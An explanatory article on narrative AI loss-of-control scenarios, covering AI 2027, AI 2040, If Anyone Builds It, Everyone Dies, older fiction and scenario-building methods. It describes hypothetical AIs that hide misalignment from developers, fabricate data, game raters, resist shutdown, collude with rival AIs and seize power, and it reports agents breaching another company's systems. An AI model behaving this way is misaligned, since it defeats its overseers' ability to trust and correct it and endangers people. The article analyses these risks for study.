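# Narrative scenarios of AI loss of control: how they are made, what supports them and what they do to audiences

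## What loss-of-control scenarios are and where they came from

A loss-of-control scenario is a step-by-step story about the future in which AI systems come to act outside human control and people cannot regain it. Research groups publish such stories as forecasts, with dates and charts, and popular authors include them within longer arguments. Novelists and film-makers have told them for about a century, and the Misalignment Museum, an exhibition in San Francisco, presents one through objects. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, which follows a fictional American company as it loses control of its AI systems. They say they wrote it because hardly anyone had tried to describe a plausible path to very advanced AI, and because most claims about the future are too vague to argue with.

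A scenario describes one specific way the future could go. Its author may think it the most likely course of events or barely possible, and much of the confusion about these stories arises because readers cannot tell which from the word "scenario" alone.

### The basic terms

The usual reference for "loss of control" is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the first edition's definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the last part, so that regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new definition is stricter, because the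 old one would have covered a week in which people saw no clear way to regain control, even if they then found an easy one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new definition because it excludes less serious cases. On this account, even a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since humanity could survive at the margins.

Other bodies define loss of control more broadly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, uses a similar test in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares a range of definitions and finds no common one.

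The choice of wording affects which events count as loss of control. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before people stopped them. This was not a loss of control under the stricter wording, because people regained control, but it may well have been a temporary one under the looser wording.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that a severe loss of control would require: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts differ widely on how likely these conditions are to occur together. Those who call it implausible argue that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

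Misalignment is the most common explanation of where the harmful tendency would come from. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a neural network on examples and feedback instead of coding its aims directly. Sometimes the feedback rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human ratings made AI systems better at convincing the raters that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. In other cases the feedback rewards the right thing, but the system learns a different aim from it. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

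The coin agent endangered nobody, but the stories become frightening when a misaligned AI is also superintelligent, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence, and *AI 2027* divides it into milestones. In its scenario, an AI that can do the work of the best human coder arrives in March 2027, one that matches the best researchers at every part of AI research in August, one vastly better than those researchers in November, and superintelligence in December.

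The story moves through these milestones so fast because of research uplift, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. An uplift of 1.5 means that a week's work with AI would have taken a week and a half without it. In the story, the uplift for algorithms (better methods, as opposed to more computing power) is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 when coding is fully automatic, 10 by June 2027 and about 50 by September. Each AI system helps to build a better one, which raises the uplift again. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible that the climb they place within 2027 could go five times faster or five times slower, taking anywhere from under three months to five years.

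### Five kinds of text that look alike

Texts with very different purposes can have an invented company, dated chapters and a narrator who knows how things turn out. They differ in how much the author has committed to, and therefore in what would show the author to be wrong.

A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability or a date that people can later check. *AI 2027* is meant as a forecast. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and it puts concrete predictions on record so that others can judge years later who was right. The story form gets in the way a little, because a story has to pick one year, while a forecast can spread probability over many. At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not) were somewhat later. Readers who concluded that the authors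 expected it in 2027 had misread them slightly, and the title encouraged that misreading.

An exploratory scenario describes what could happen without predicting that it will. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote a set of year-by-year storylines with several possible endings to show how different assumptions about AI progress and the concentration of power lead to different problems for policymakers. Events cannot refute the set, because CFG did not say which storyline would come true, but the set can still be bad if its storylines are incoherent or leave out the case that matters. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has also published an exploratory scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, the leading company has two strong American rivals only one month behind, whereas *AI 2027* had a single dominant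 firm.

AI Futures Project has also used a story to make a recommendation. Its *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, came out in July 2026 and describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios, in *First look* (2026), reported that the plan depends on an international deal and a "verified slowdown". Because the plan is a recommendation, it would not be proved wrong if governments ignored it. It would fail if its steps would not work even when governments took them, or if no government could ever be brought to take them.

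Some scenarios accompany an argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The middle part of the book tells how a fictional AI, Sable, might do it. Because the story describes only one way this could happen, finding a hole in Sable's plan doesn't answer the argument, nor should readers be more convinced because they find the plan gripping.

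D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) is about a defence computer that takes over the world. Because it is fiction, it does not commit Jones to any claim about the real future, including when such a takeover might happen.

These kinds overlap in practice, sometimes within one text. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the catastrophic ending of *AI 2027* by asking what seemed most plausible at each step. For the hopeful ending, they started from the same point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The hopeful ending is therefore a conditional forecast, which is easy to mistake for advice. They state in the text that it is not a recommendation and that they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending.

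### From *R.U.R.* to *AI 2027*

The idea that machines could take control is older than the computer. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains a long argument that machines will evolve past their makers, though they never take control in the story. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that Alan Turing cited the novel when he wrote about machines taking control.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which premiered in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot". In the play, a company manufactures artificial workers and sells them everywhere. The workers take over human labour, then fight human wars, and finally rise up and kill everyone but one man. Čapek's robots are closer to artificial people than to machines. Their revolt resembles a workers' revolution and does not require them to be cleverer than their makers.

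In a 1965 essay, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The takeoff in modern scenarios follows Good's argument and adds dates.

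*Colossus* appeared the following year, and Joseph Sargent's film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, followed in 1970. The United States gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection. When the two governments cut the link, the machines use their missiles to force them to restore it, and soon they rule jointly. The safeguard against human interference makes the takeover irreversible. In both endings of *AI 2027*, two rival nations' machines also bypass their owners and reach an agreement with each other.

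Kokotajlo moved the form from fiction towards forecasting. In August 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, he posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year history of the near future that he tried to make as realistic as possible. *AI 2027* later said that the post got many things wrong but foresaw $100 million training runs and sweeping American export controls on AI chips more than a year before ChatGPT's release. That record is part of why people paid attention when he and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The new scenario was a much larger effort, supported by research supplements and about 25 tabletop exercises (role-plays in which participants act for governments, companies and AI systems). The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

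### The plot of *AI 2027*

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, which narrows OpenBrain's lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, is better at coding than any human. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, but it is misaligned because its training rewarded success at tasks and the appearance of honesty. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers find warning signs but no proof, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

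In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the government's trust and gains control of the economy and the military. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace and merge their interests in a joint successor, Consensus-1. Robot factories spread across the planet. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

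In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. They then build models whose reasoning humans can read, and use these to develop an aligned superintelligence in 2028. It makes a deal with China's AI, which is misaligned and betrays its own government. Humanity survives and begins to settle the solar system. The scenario leaves open whether the small committee that controls the AIs ever gives up its power.

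### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

Nearly all loss-of-control stories use one of two basic plots, or a mixture of the two. One is the sudden takeover, in which AI systems gain the means to overpower people and act before anyone can stop them. This story has a villain and a turning point, and the humans usually find out too late. Bengio and colleagues call it "active" loss of control when the AI systems themselves undermine human oversight.

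In the other plot, firms, governments and armies hand over one decision after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until human wishes have little effect on what happens. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and state. Bengio and colleagues class such cases as "passive" loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

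The race ending of *AI 2027* is a takeover story, but much of it reads like a story of gradual loss of control. The narrator names December 2027 as the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, and the killing starts two and a half years later. In between, the economy booms, officials almost always accept the AI's recommendations, and people trust it more with each week that passes without trouble.

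## How a written scenario is produced

Kokotajlo and his co-authors drafted *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and asking at each point what would most likely happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the whole draft and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and they arrived at the race ending. Afterwards they added the more hopeful slowdown branch, which went through several versions.

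Starting again is slow, but it helps writers notice when later events depend on implausible earlier ones, which is a common fault. By the time they reach 2029, they know what had to happen in 2026 for the plot to work, and on a second pass they can check whether it was plausible.

The grounds for each step get weaker as the story goes on, though the tone stays equally confident. For 2025 and 2026, the writers mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the story, so the trends accelerate and the writers had to guess by how much. For October 2027, they were guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

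They could have written only that such a system would find some way to win, but they thought such an abstract claim would waste much of the project's value. AI 2027 treats Agent-4's aims in the same way. It says researchers have reached no consensus on what goals an early human-level AI would have, but it gives Agent-4 a definite set: to keep doing AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and to avoid shutdown. A supplement discusses the other possibilities.

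More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of AI governance specialists and dozens of technical specialists. Scott Alexander then rewrote the prose of the four researchers who had worked out the content. The researchers joke that the fun parts are his and the boring parts are theirs, but readers can't tell whether a vivid detail came from the forecasting or from the rewrite.

Criticism continued after publication, and the AI Futures Project offered to pay for it. On its *About Us* page, the group promises $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

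### The tabletop exercise

People playing roles in tabletop exercises first tried out much of the plot. Kokotajlo and colleagues give different counts of these exercises. The scenario's front page gives about 25, while *About Us* gives "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants, in one paragraph and over 30 in another. The counts may date from different months. By any of these counts, the group ran enough exercises to see a range of outcomes but too few to estimate how often each would happen.

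Each exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Play begins at April 2027 in the *AI 2027* story, when the leading American company has just built its superhuman coder and China is running a stolen copy. Research is speeding up on both sides.

AI Futures Project starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before anyone has automated research engineering, and that no company's security is likely to be good enough to stop China in the near future. After April 2027, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves, and the players have to decide which ones.

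Most exercises end with superintelligence. In some, the governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes turns out to be misaligned. Every exercise includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

Someone writing a scenario alone can, without noticing, make actors ignore their own interests for the convenience of the plot. For example, the Chinese government might wait while the Americans deliberate because the next chapter needs it to. Role-play makes this less common because each player pursues the goals of one role, and a person who has spent two hours trying to do well for China will not wait to suit the plot.

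One limit of these games is that a congressional staffer playing the Chinese leadership acts on their own idea of what that leadership wants. Another is that every game starts after the superhuman coder has been built and the theft has happened, so the results can't be used to estimate how likely that starting point is.

### Scenario scrutiny

Writers can also use a scenario to test a policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and seeing where this becomes difficult. The test is whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the constraints it faces. If an actor has an obvious move it hasn't made, the writer must either let it make the move or explain why it doesn't.

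One proposal is to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. Retraining worked tolerably well when earlier machines replaced workers. In a story where AI can do all knowledge work, the displaced office workers move into manual jobs, and the writer then has to say how long automated researchers take to solve robotics. If they take a few years, retraining helps for only that long.

The group's best example comes from drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. Each government would gain by carrying on in secret while the other stopped, and each knows this about the other. For a deal to be robust, each side must therefore be able to check what the other's data centres are doing, and much of the technology for that did not exist. The writers concluded that an agreement would be "much more difficult" without it. So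 they went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop verification technology, which they called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". The exercise also led the group to revise its view of what governments should be working on now.

This is the strongest evidence that the method does something an ordinary policy paper might not. A dated story that includes a verified pause must have the verification equipment in place by the day inspectors need it, while a policy paper can recommend the pause and put off explaining how to verify it.

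The method can also be unfair. AI Futures Project tests the idea of making AI companies legally liable for harm by placing it in the autumn of 2027 in its own scenario, when OpenBrain must choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead. Liability makes no difference there. But a supporter of liability may be worried mainly about criminals misusing AI in a world where courts still function, and testing the policy fairly would then require a different scenario. AI Futures Project accepts this objection. It says scrutiny works best on "grand plan" proposals, and for smaller ones it suggests asking how far the writer had to depart from the most likely future before the policy made a difference.

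One reader commented under the post that the equilibrium question fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The group had partly allowed for this in a footnote, where it wrote that actors may misjudge their interests or fail to coordinate, but that a writer who relies on this should explain why. Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The group compares it to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the contract.

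Kokotajlo wants something stricter. In August 2026 he told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that policymakers should war-game their AI plans with someone in the room whose job is to break them. His example was a Japanese rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942. By his account, the officer playing the Americans had his fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans wouldn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know.

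### Writing several futures at once

*AI 2027* follows a single path until it branches near the end. Government foresight units and companies such as Shell more often list uncertainties first, then write several stories in which they turn out differently.

The Centre for Future Generations developed a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible sets of answers. The team looked at the answers in pairs and threes and discarded the combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. They sorted the rest into about ten groups and wrote a year-by-year story for each.

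They dropped the security of AI companies as a separate factor because it mattered mainly through its effects on other factors, such as how far China lags behind. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a security failure is a turning point in the plot. They also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they thought misuse mattered more for policy, not because they considered such futures unlikely. The number of gloomy stories in the finished set is therefore not a measure of how likely they thought gloomy futures were.

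A group of 20 experts commented on the drafts, and their objections changed the plots. The first version of the arms-race story ended in open conflict. Some reviewers thought governments might settle into a long standoff instead, so the team wrote both endings.

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios, arranged by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. These two axes help readers navigate the scenarios, but the stories themselves came from the longer procedure. Each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", for instance, a company stakes everything on one enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors leave and society gets a few quiet years to adapt to the AI it already has. If it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for public download, hackers strip out its safeguards,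 and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows. One of the ten endings is a loss-of-control story. The team considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were both among the 20 experts, and CFG took its upper limits on computing power partly from their projections, so these scenarios are not an independent check on *AI 2027*.

The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) had published its own set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), a little earlier. It began as preparation for the Bletchley Park summit and drew on more than 70 experts. It scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on the capability of AI systems, access to them, their safety, how widely people use them and global cooperation. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", for example, capability and access score 5 while safety and cooperation score 1.

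The writers left out any new action by the British government, an approach they call "policy off", so that officials can add a policy to each story and see how it performs. They also left out any scenario in which things go well, because it would give officials no problems to test policies against. GO-Science warns that this omission doesn't mean a good outcome is implausible, and that it would be unrealistic to expect the government to do nothing until 2030.

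Two uncertainties can illustrate how the methods differ: whether AI comes to automate AI research, and whether the United States and China race to build it.

Someone using the *AI 2027* method picks the more likely answer to the first question, for example that AI research is automated. Assuming that answer, the writer then decides whether a race is more likely than not. If so, the writer has a single story with automated research and a race, and moves on to how the Chinese intelligence services respond. The story would read the same whether the writer was 55% or 95% sure of each answer.

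CFG's team started with all four combinations of whether AI research is automated and whether there is a race. They ruled out a race without automated research because they doubted that governments would make AI a national security priority unless it was improving very fast. That left three stories: neither automation nor a race, automation without a race, and both.

GO-Science would put both questions on a scale, pick a few contrasting positions and leave out any story that turned out well. Its published set suggests that this would exclude scenarios that combine very capable AI with close cooperation between countries, since none of the five does so. The two scenarios with the most capable AI score 1 and 2 for global cooperation, and the highest score, 3, goes to the scenario in which AI falls short of expectations.

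So the choice of method should depend on what the reader needs to know. An official who wants a policy that holds up in many different futures needs a set of scenarios. Following one path in detail is better for finding out whether a particular treaty could work at all, since that is how the verification problem was discovered.

### The costs of a single path

AI Futures Project concedes that readers can't tell which parts of a scenario its writers are confident about, because a story doesn't give its events probabilities, such as a 38% chance that the United States nationalises AI. It also concedes that readers can't tell which details the rest of the plot depends on, so debates focus on trivial ones. To address these problems, the group added footnotes, research supplements and expandable boxes to *AI 2027*. Two of the boxes mark the end of 2026 and October 2027 as points in the story where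 the writers' uncertainty grows.

These help people who read them, but many people evidently did not. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the group added a notice to the top of the page "to prevent misunderstandings" about what the year 2027 meant.

AI Futures Project also warns that someone who has written out a future in detail may feel surer of it while still being confused about the parts the story skipped. Outside reviewers can point out those parts. The group argues that writing a scenario still leaves people less confused than abstract argument does. This is plausible, but the group offers only examples as support and no measurements.

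The drawback that worries the group most is anchoring, which here means treating one story as the future and planning only for that. The best single guess may still be unlikely, and vivid detail makes it seem more likely than it is. The remedy is to recommend policies that would work in many futures and to write more scenarios with different starting points. But scenarios take a long time to write, and the group's next large one took up most of its time for a year.

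### *AI 2040*: a scenario built around a plan

That scenario was *AI 2040: Plan A*. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues had asked what each actor would most likely do. This time they did so for every actor except the American government, which does what they recommend. The plan is a recommendation, but AI Futures Project describes the effects of carrying it out as predictions.

Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the scenario's rule in *Introducing Plan A*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America whenever that serves their interests. The writers therefore had to work hardest on the points where other countries might refuse or cheat, above all on why China would sign. They answer that China shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie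 would suit it.

In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expected it sooner, but that 2030 matched the central estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. He also said the group wanted its scenarios to cover different years.

The story opens with an AI transparency law in 2027 that changes little. In 2028, AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five options. Plan D is to race at full speed. Plan C is to slow down by a few months but keep the lead over China, and Plan B adds measures to hold China back, which could go as far as sabotage or military strikes. Plan S is to halt development altogether. Plan A is a deal with China, which the two governments make in 2029.

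Under the deal, the two countries take joint control of the supply of AI chips and send them only to data centres that both can inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips. AI companies must publish their research and how they train their models, while customers' conversations with chatbots stay private. Kokotajlo hopes this openness will also let companies in other countries catch up, so no single firm or government controls the most powerful systems.

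The writers then asked what would happen if the deal collapsed. By then the world would have many more chips than at the start, so a new race would go even faster. They therefore gave the new data centres kill switches that either government can use. For anyone who distrusts the switches, Kokotajlo suggests a cruder measure, building the American data centres in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

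AI capability rises by agreed steps until the mid-2030s, when the governments pause at about the level of the best human experts. Even at this pace, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarised a long interview with Kokotajlo. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander says starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Vast numbers of expert-level AIs, under heavy guard, work on how to align superintelligence. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander admits that it comes so soon only for the sake of the narrative, and that it would be fine to wait until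 2100 at that point.

The reasons for the delay before the handover are firmer. Treaties break down, and chips improve until dangerous AI no longer needs a large data centre. Inspectors might also never find 1.5% of chips. The group calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so the deal must achieve its purpose before then.

That calculation depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research, which the group is unsure about. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen's (2026) best guess is that a tenth of the computing power would make progress to superintelligence six times slower, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. A few weeks later, Kokotajlo told Lawfare it was about three times slower, which falls outside that range. If the same ratio holds for each further factor of ten, a secret project with a hundredth of the computing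 power would be 36 times slower on Larsen's figure but only 9 times slower on Kokotajlo's, which would leave the plan much less time to spare.

Scenario scrutiny is supposed to catch actors who ignore their own incentives, but the special rule for America exempts the most important actor. One reader pointed out, in a comment under AI Futures Project's launch post, that a president who thought AI companies had become too powerful would have strong political reasons to take them over, and that the scenario doesn't consider this. The story can therefore show what might follow if Washington adopted the plan, but not that Washington would adopt it. The group doesn't claim otherwise. Rodriguez and Cox report that it gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

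The plan still had gaps after it was written out in detail. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario gives the deal no procedures for making decisions, though it explains at length how the two governments would watch each other's computers and destroy them if necessary. Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story until the agreement with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate AI at home first and then invite China to match it. Larsen has included a "domestic-first" version in a list of scenarios he would like someone to write.

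## The arguments that carry the story from one step to the next

Writing a scenario in order can show that each event could follow from the one before. To expect that it would, a reader has to accept some general claims about AI and about people. The takeover plot rests on five:

1. AI systems automate AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. Training gives AI systems aims that nobody chose.
3. A system with such aims behaves well while it is too weak to win a conflict.
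4. Competition keeps developers from pausing, even after warning signs.
5. A system far more capable than humans can take power and keep it.

*AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* use all five arguments but depend most on different ones. Because *AI 2027* gives dates, its story depends on research speeding up on schedule. Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on when superintelligence will arrive, as Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book. Their argument is about what would happen if somebody built it with present methods, so it depends most on the claims about aims and power.

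Each claim is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Reasoning can show that most goals are easier to reach with more resources, but finding out whether training gives AI systems such goals requires observing the systems.

### AI research speeds up

Much of AI research is done at a computer and consists of writing code, running experiments and choosing the next ones. Once AI can do this work, a company can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, and they can build better AI researchers. *AI 2027* depends on this argument from March 2027, when OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Without the speed-up, Agent-4 might arrive years after Agent-3 instead of six months, and OpenBrain's staff would have time to understand one system before building the next.

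Critics object that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A laboratory that hires a hundred times more chemists but buys no more equipment won't make discoveries a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept this and allow for it in their scenario. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are each thinking about 50 times faster than a human, making them equivalent to 15 million researchers. That is about 5,000 times the roughly 3,000 people OpenBrain employed in early 2026, yet its algorithms improve only 50 times faster. Computing power, the source of about half of all progress, still grows at its normal rate. So when algorithms improve ten times faster in June of that year, overall progress is only about five times faster.

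Faster research also reaches its limits sooner. Suppose that under human researchers the cost of training a certain model halves every year. If AI made research 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but improvements that would have lasted human researchers five to ten years would run out in 18 to 37 days. The plot therefore works only if there are enough undiscovered improvements to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Whether there are is an empirical question that measurements of how much today's AI speeds up research cannot settle.

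*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises a different doubt, that the first AIs to match humans might take the danger of superintelligence more seriously than people do and oppose building it until somebody knows how to do so safely. Agent-4 is in roughly this position in *AI 2027*. It holds back on research that would lead to its own replacement until it can design a successor that serves it. If it had failed to design one, the takeoff might have stalled, but a misaligned system would already have been running much of OpenBrain's daily work.

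### Training produces aims that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in chapters 2 and 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can build an AI that works but can't read its aims in the numbers that make it up. Developers start with billions of random numbers, and an automatic process repeatedly adjusts each one towards better answers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant, which takes soil, water and sunlight but no knowledge of DNA. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the argument step by step.

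They then use human evolution to show how the aims can go wrong. Evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food, and so gave them a taste for sugar. For most of human history, that taste led people to energy. Then people learned to make sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Soares made the same point about Doritos on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he said that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one after "a technological upgrade". An AI trained to win human approval might likewise acquire an aim that looks like helpfulness only while its options are limited. With more power, it might drug people to make them express happiness.

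*AI 2027* describes the process in more detail in its chapter on September 2027. Training first succeeds in teaching the model to act as a helpful and honest assistant. Longer training on difficult tasks then rewards results, which gradually changes the model's idea of honesty until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie. The model also learns to gather information and resources to be more helpful. Working out each time why these are useful takes computing power, so training gradually removes that step, and the model comes to pursue them for their own sake.

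Kraus answers that AI companies can pause training, look at the results, invent tests and change the process, which nobody could do with evolution. The companies also need products that customers will buy and that comply with the law. On this view, training an AI is closer to breeding dogs than to natural selection, and breeders have been quite good at producing friendly dogs.

A dog, however, doesn't know what its breeder is looking for, while an AI system may know what its trainers are looking for. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 sometimes fabricates data. It does this less often as its honesty training goes on, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. An engineer's tests help only if the system doesn't learn to pass them for the wrong reasons, so the reply to Kraus depends on the claim that misaligned systems can hide their misalignment.

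Kraus also suggests that training might not have to work perfectly, because developers could use fairly well-behaved AI to work out how to align the next generation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the method works, and OpenBrain's researchers use models whose reasoning they can read to develop an aligned superintelligence. *AI 2027* differs greatly from Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, though readers often treat them as making the same case.

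### Why strange aims would be dangerous ones

An AI with odd aims, such as writing limericks all day, could be harmless. Both works therefore need a further argument about instrumental goals, which are things an agent wants because they help it get something else, to get from odd aims to a takeover.

The argument begins with the claim that intelligence and final aims can vary independently, so a very intelligent system need not have aims that humans would recognise as worthwhile. The next step is that very different final aims call for similar means. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page of the book's online supplement, uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it will still avoid being crushed by a truck, because then it could not fetch the coffee.

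Chapter 5 of the book applies this to superintelligence. In *Instrumental Convergence*, also part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a system would want to survive, acquire resources, improve its own abilities and stop humans from building a rival, almost whatever its final aims were. It would prefer quick and reliable plans, especially ones that leave few decisions to anyone else. The system needn't hate people to do any of this. Chapter 5 compares it to humans, who destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land. *Resources for Chapter 5* adds that being useful wouldn't keep people safe, because humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

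*Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* explains that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of possible goals from the claim that superintelligent agents would actually pursue it. This argument tends to conflate the two. Money is useful for almost any human plan, yet few people rob banks, partly because they might get caught and partly because they think it wrong. A much stronger agent would have less reason to worry about getting caught. Whether it would have anything like scruples is again the question of alignment, which the usefulness of power doesn't settle.

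Whether an AI would seek control also depends on what its aims are. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* grants that an agent which always maximises some quantity will often seek to control everything that affects that quantity. But some aims are easy to satisfy, and others concern only the near future. For example, an AI whose aim is to finish today's invoices by midnight has nothing to gain from taking over the world.

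Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that trained systems won't have such tidy aims. They expect a superintelligence to care about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things. Their argument requires only some of these to be open-ended, because even one open-ended aim would give the system a use for more resources. This reply is good if training produces a large and random collection of aims, but weak if training mostly produces limited aims tied to the task at hand.

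*AI 2027* gives reasons beyond the general argument about instrumental goals for Agent-4 to seek survival and power. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because it happens to them all the time, but the collective they form tries to preserve itself and grow, for much the same reasons that companies do. In the scenario, training has also directly rewarded habits such as gaining knowledge and power. The plot could therefore remain plausible even if the general argument turned out to be weak, provided that training really did reward those habits.

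### The system that waits

An AI that wants something its developers don't want has a reason to hide it, since they would retrain the AI or switch it off if they found out. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to avoid looking suspicious at least until a copy of it is running somewhere its developers can't see. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 as long as it looks aligned, and that gains it more than running on a stolen server would.

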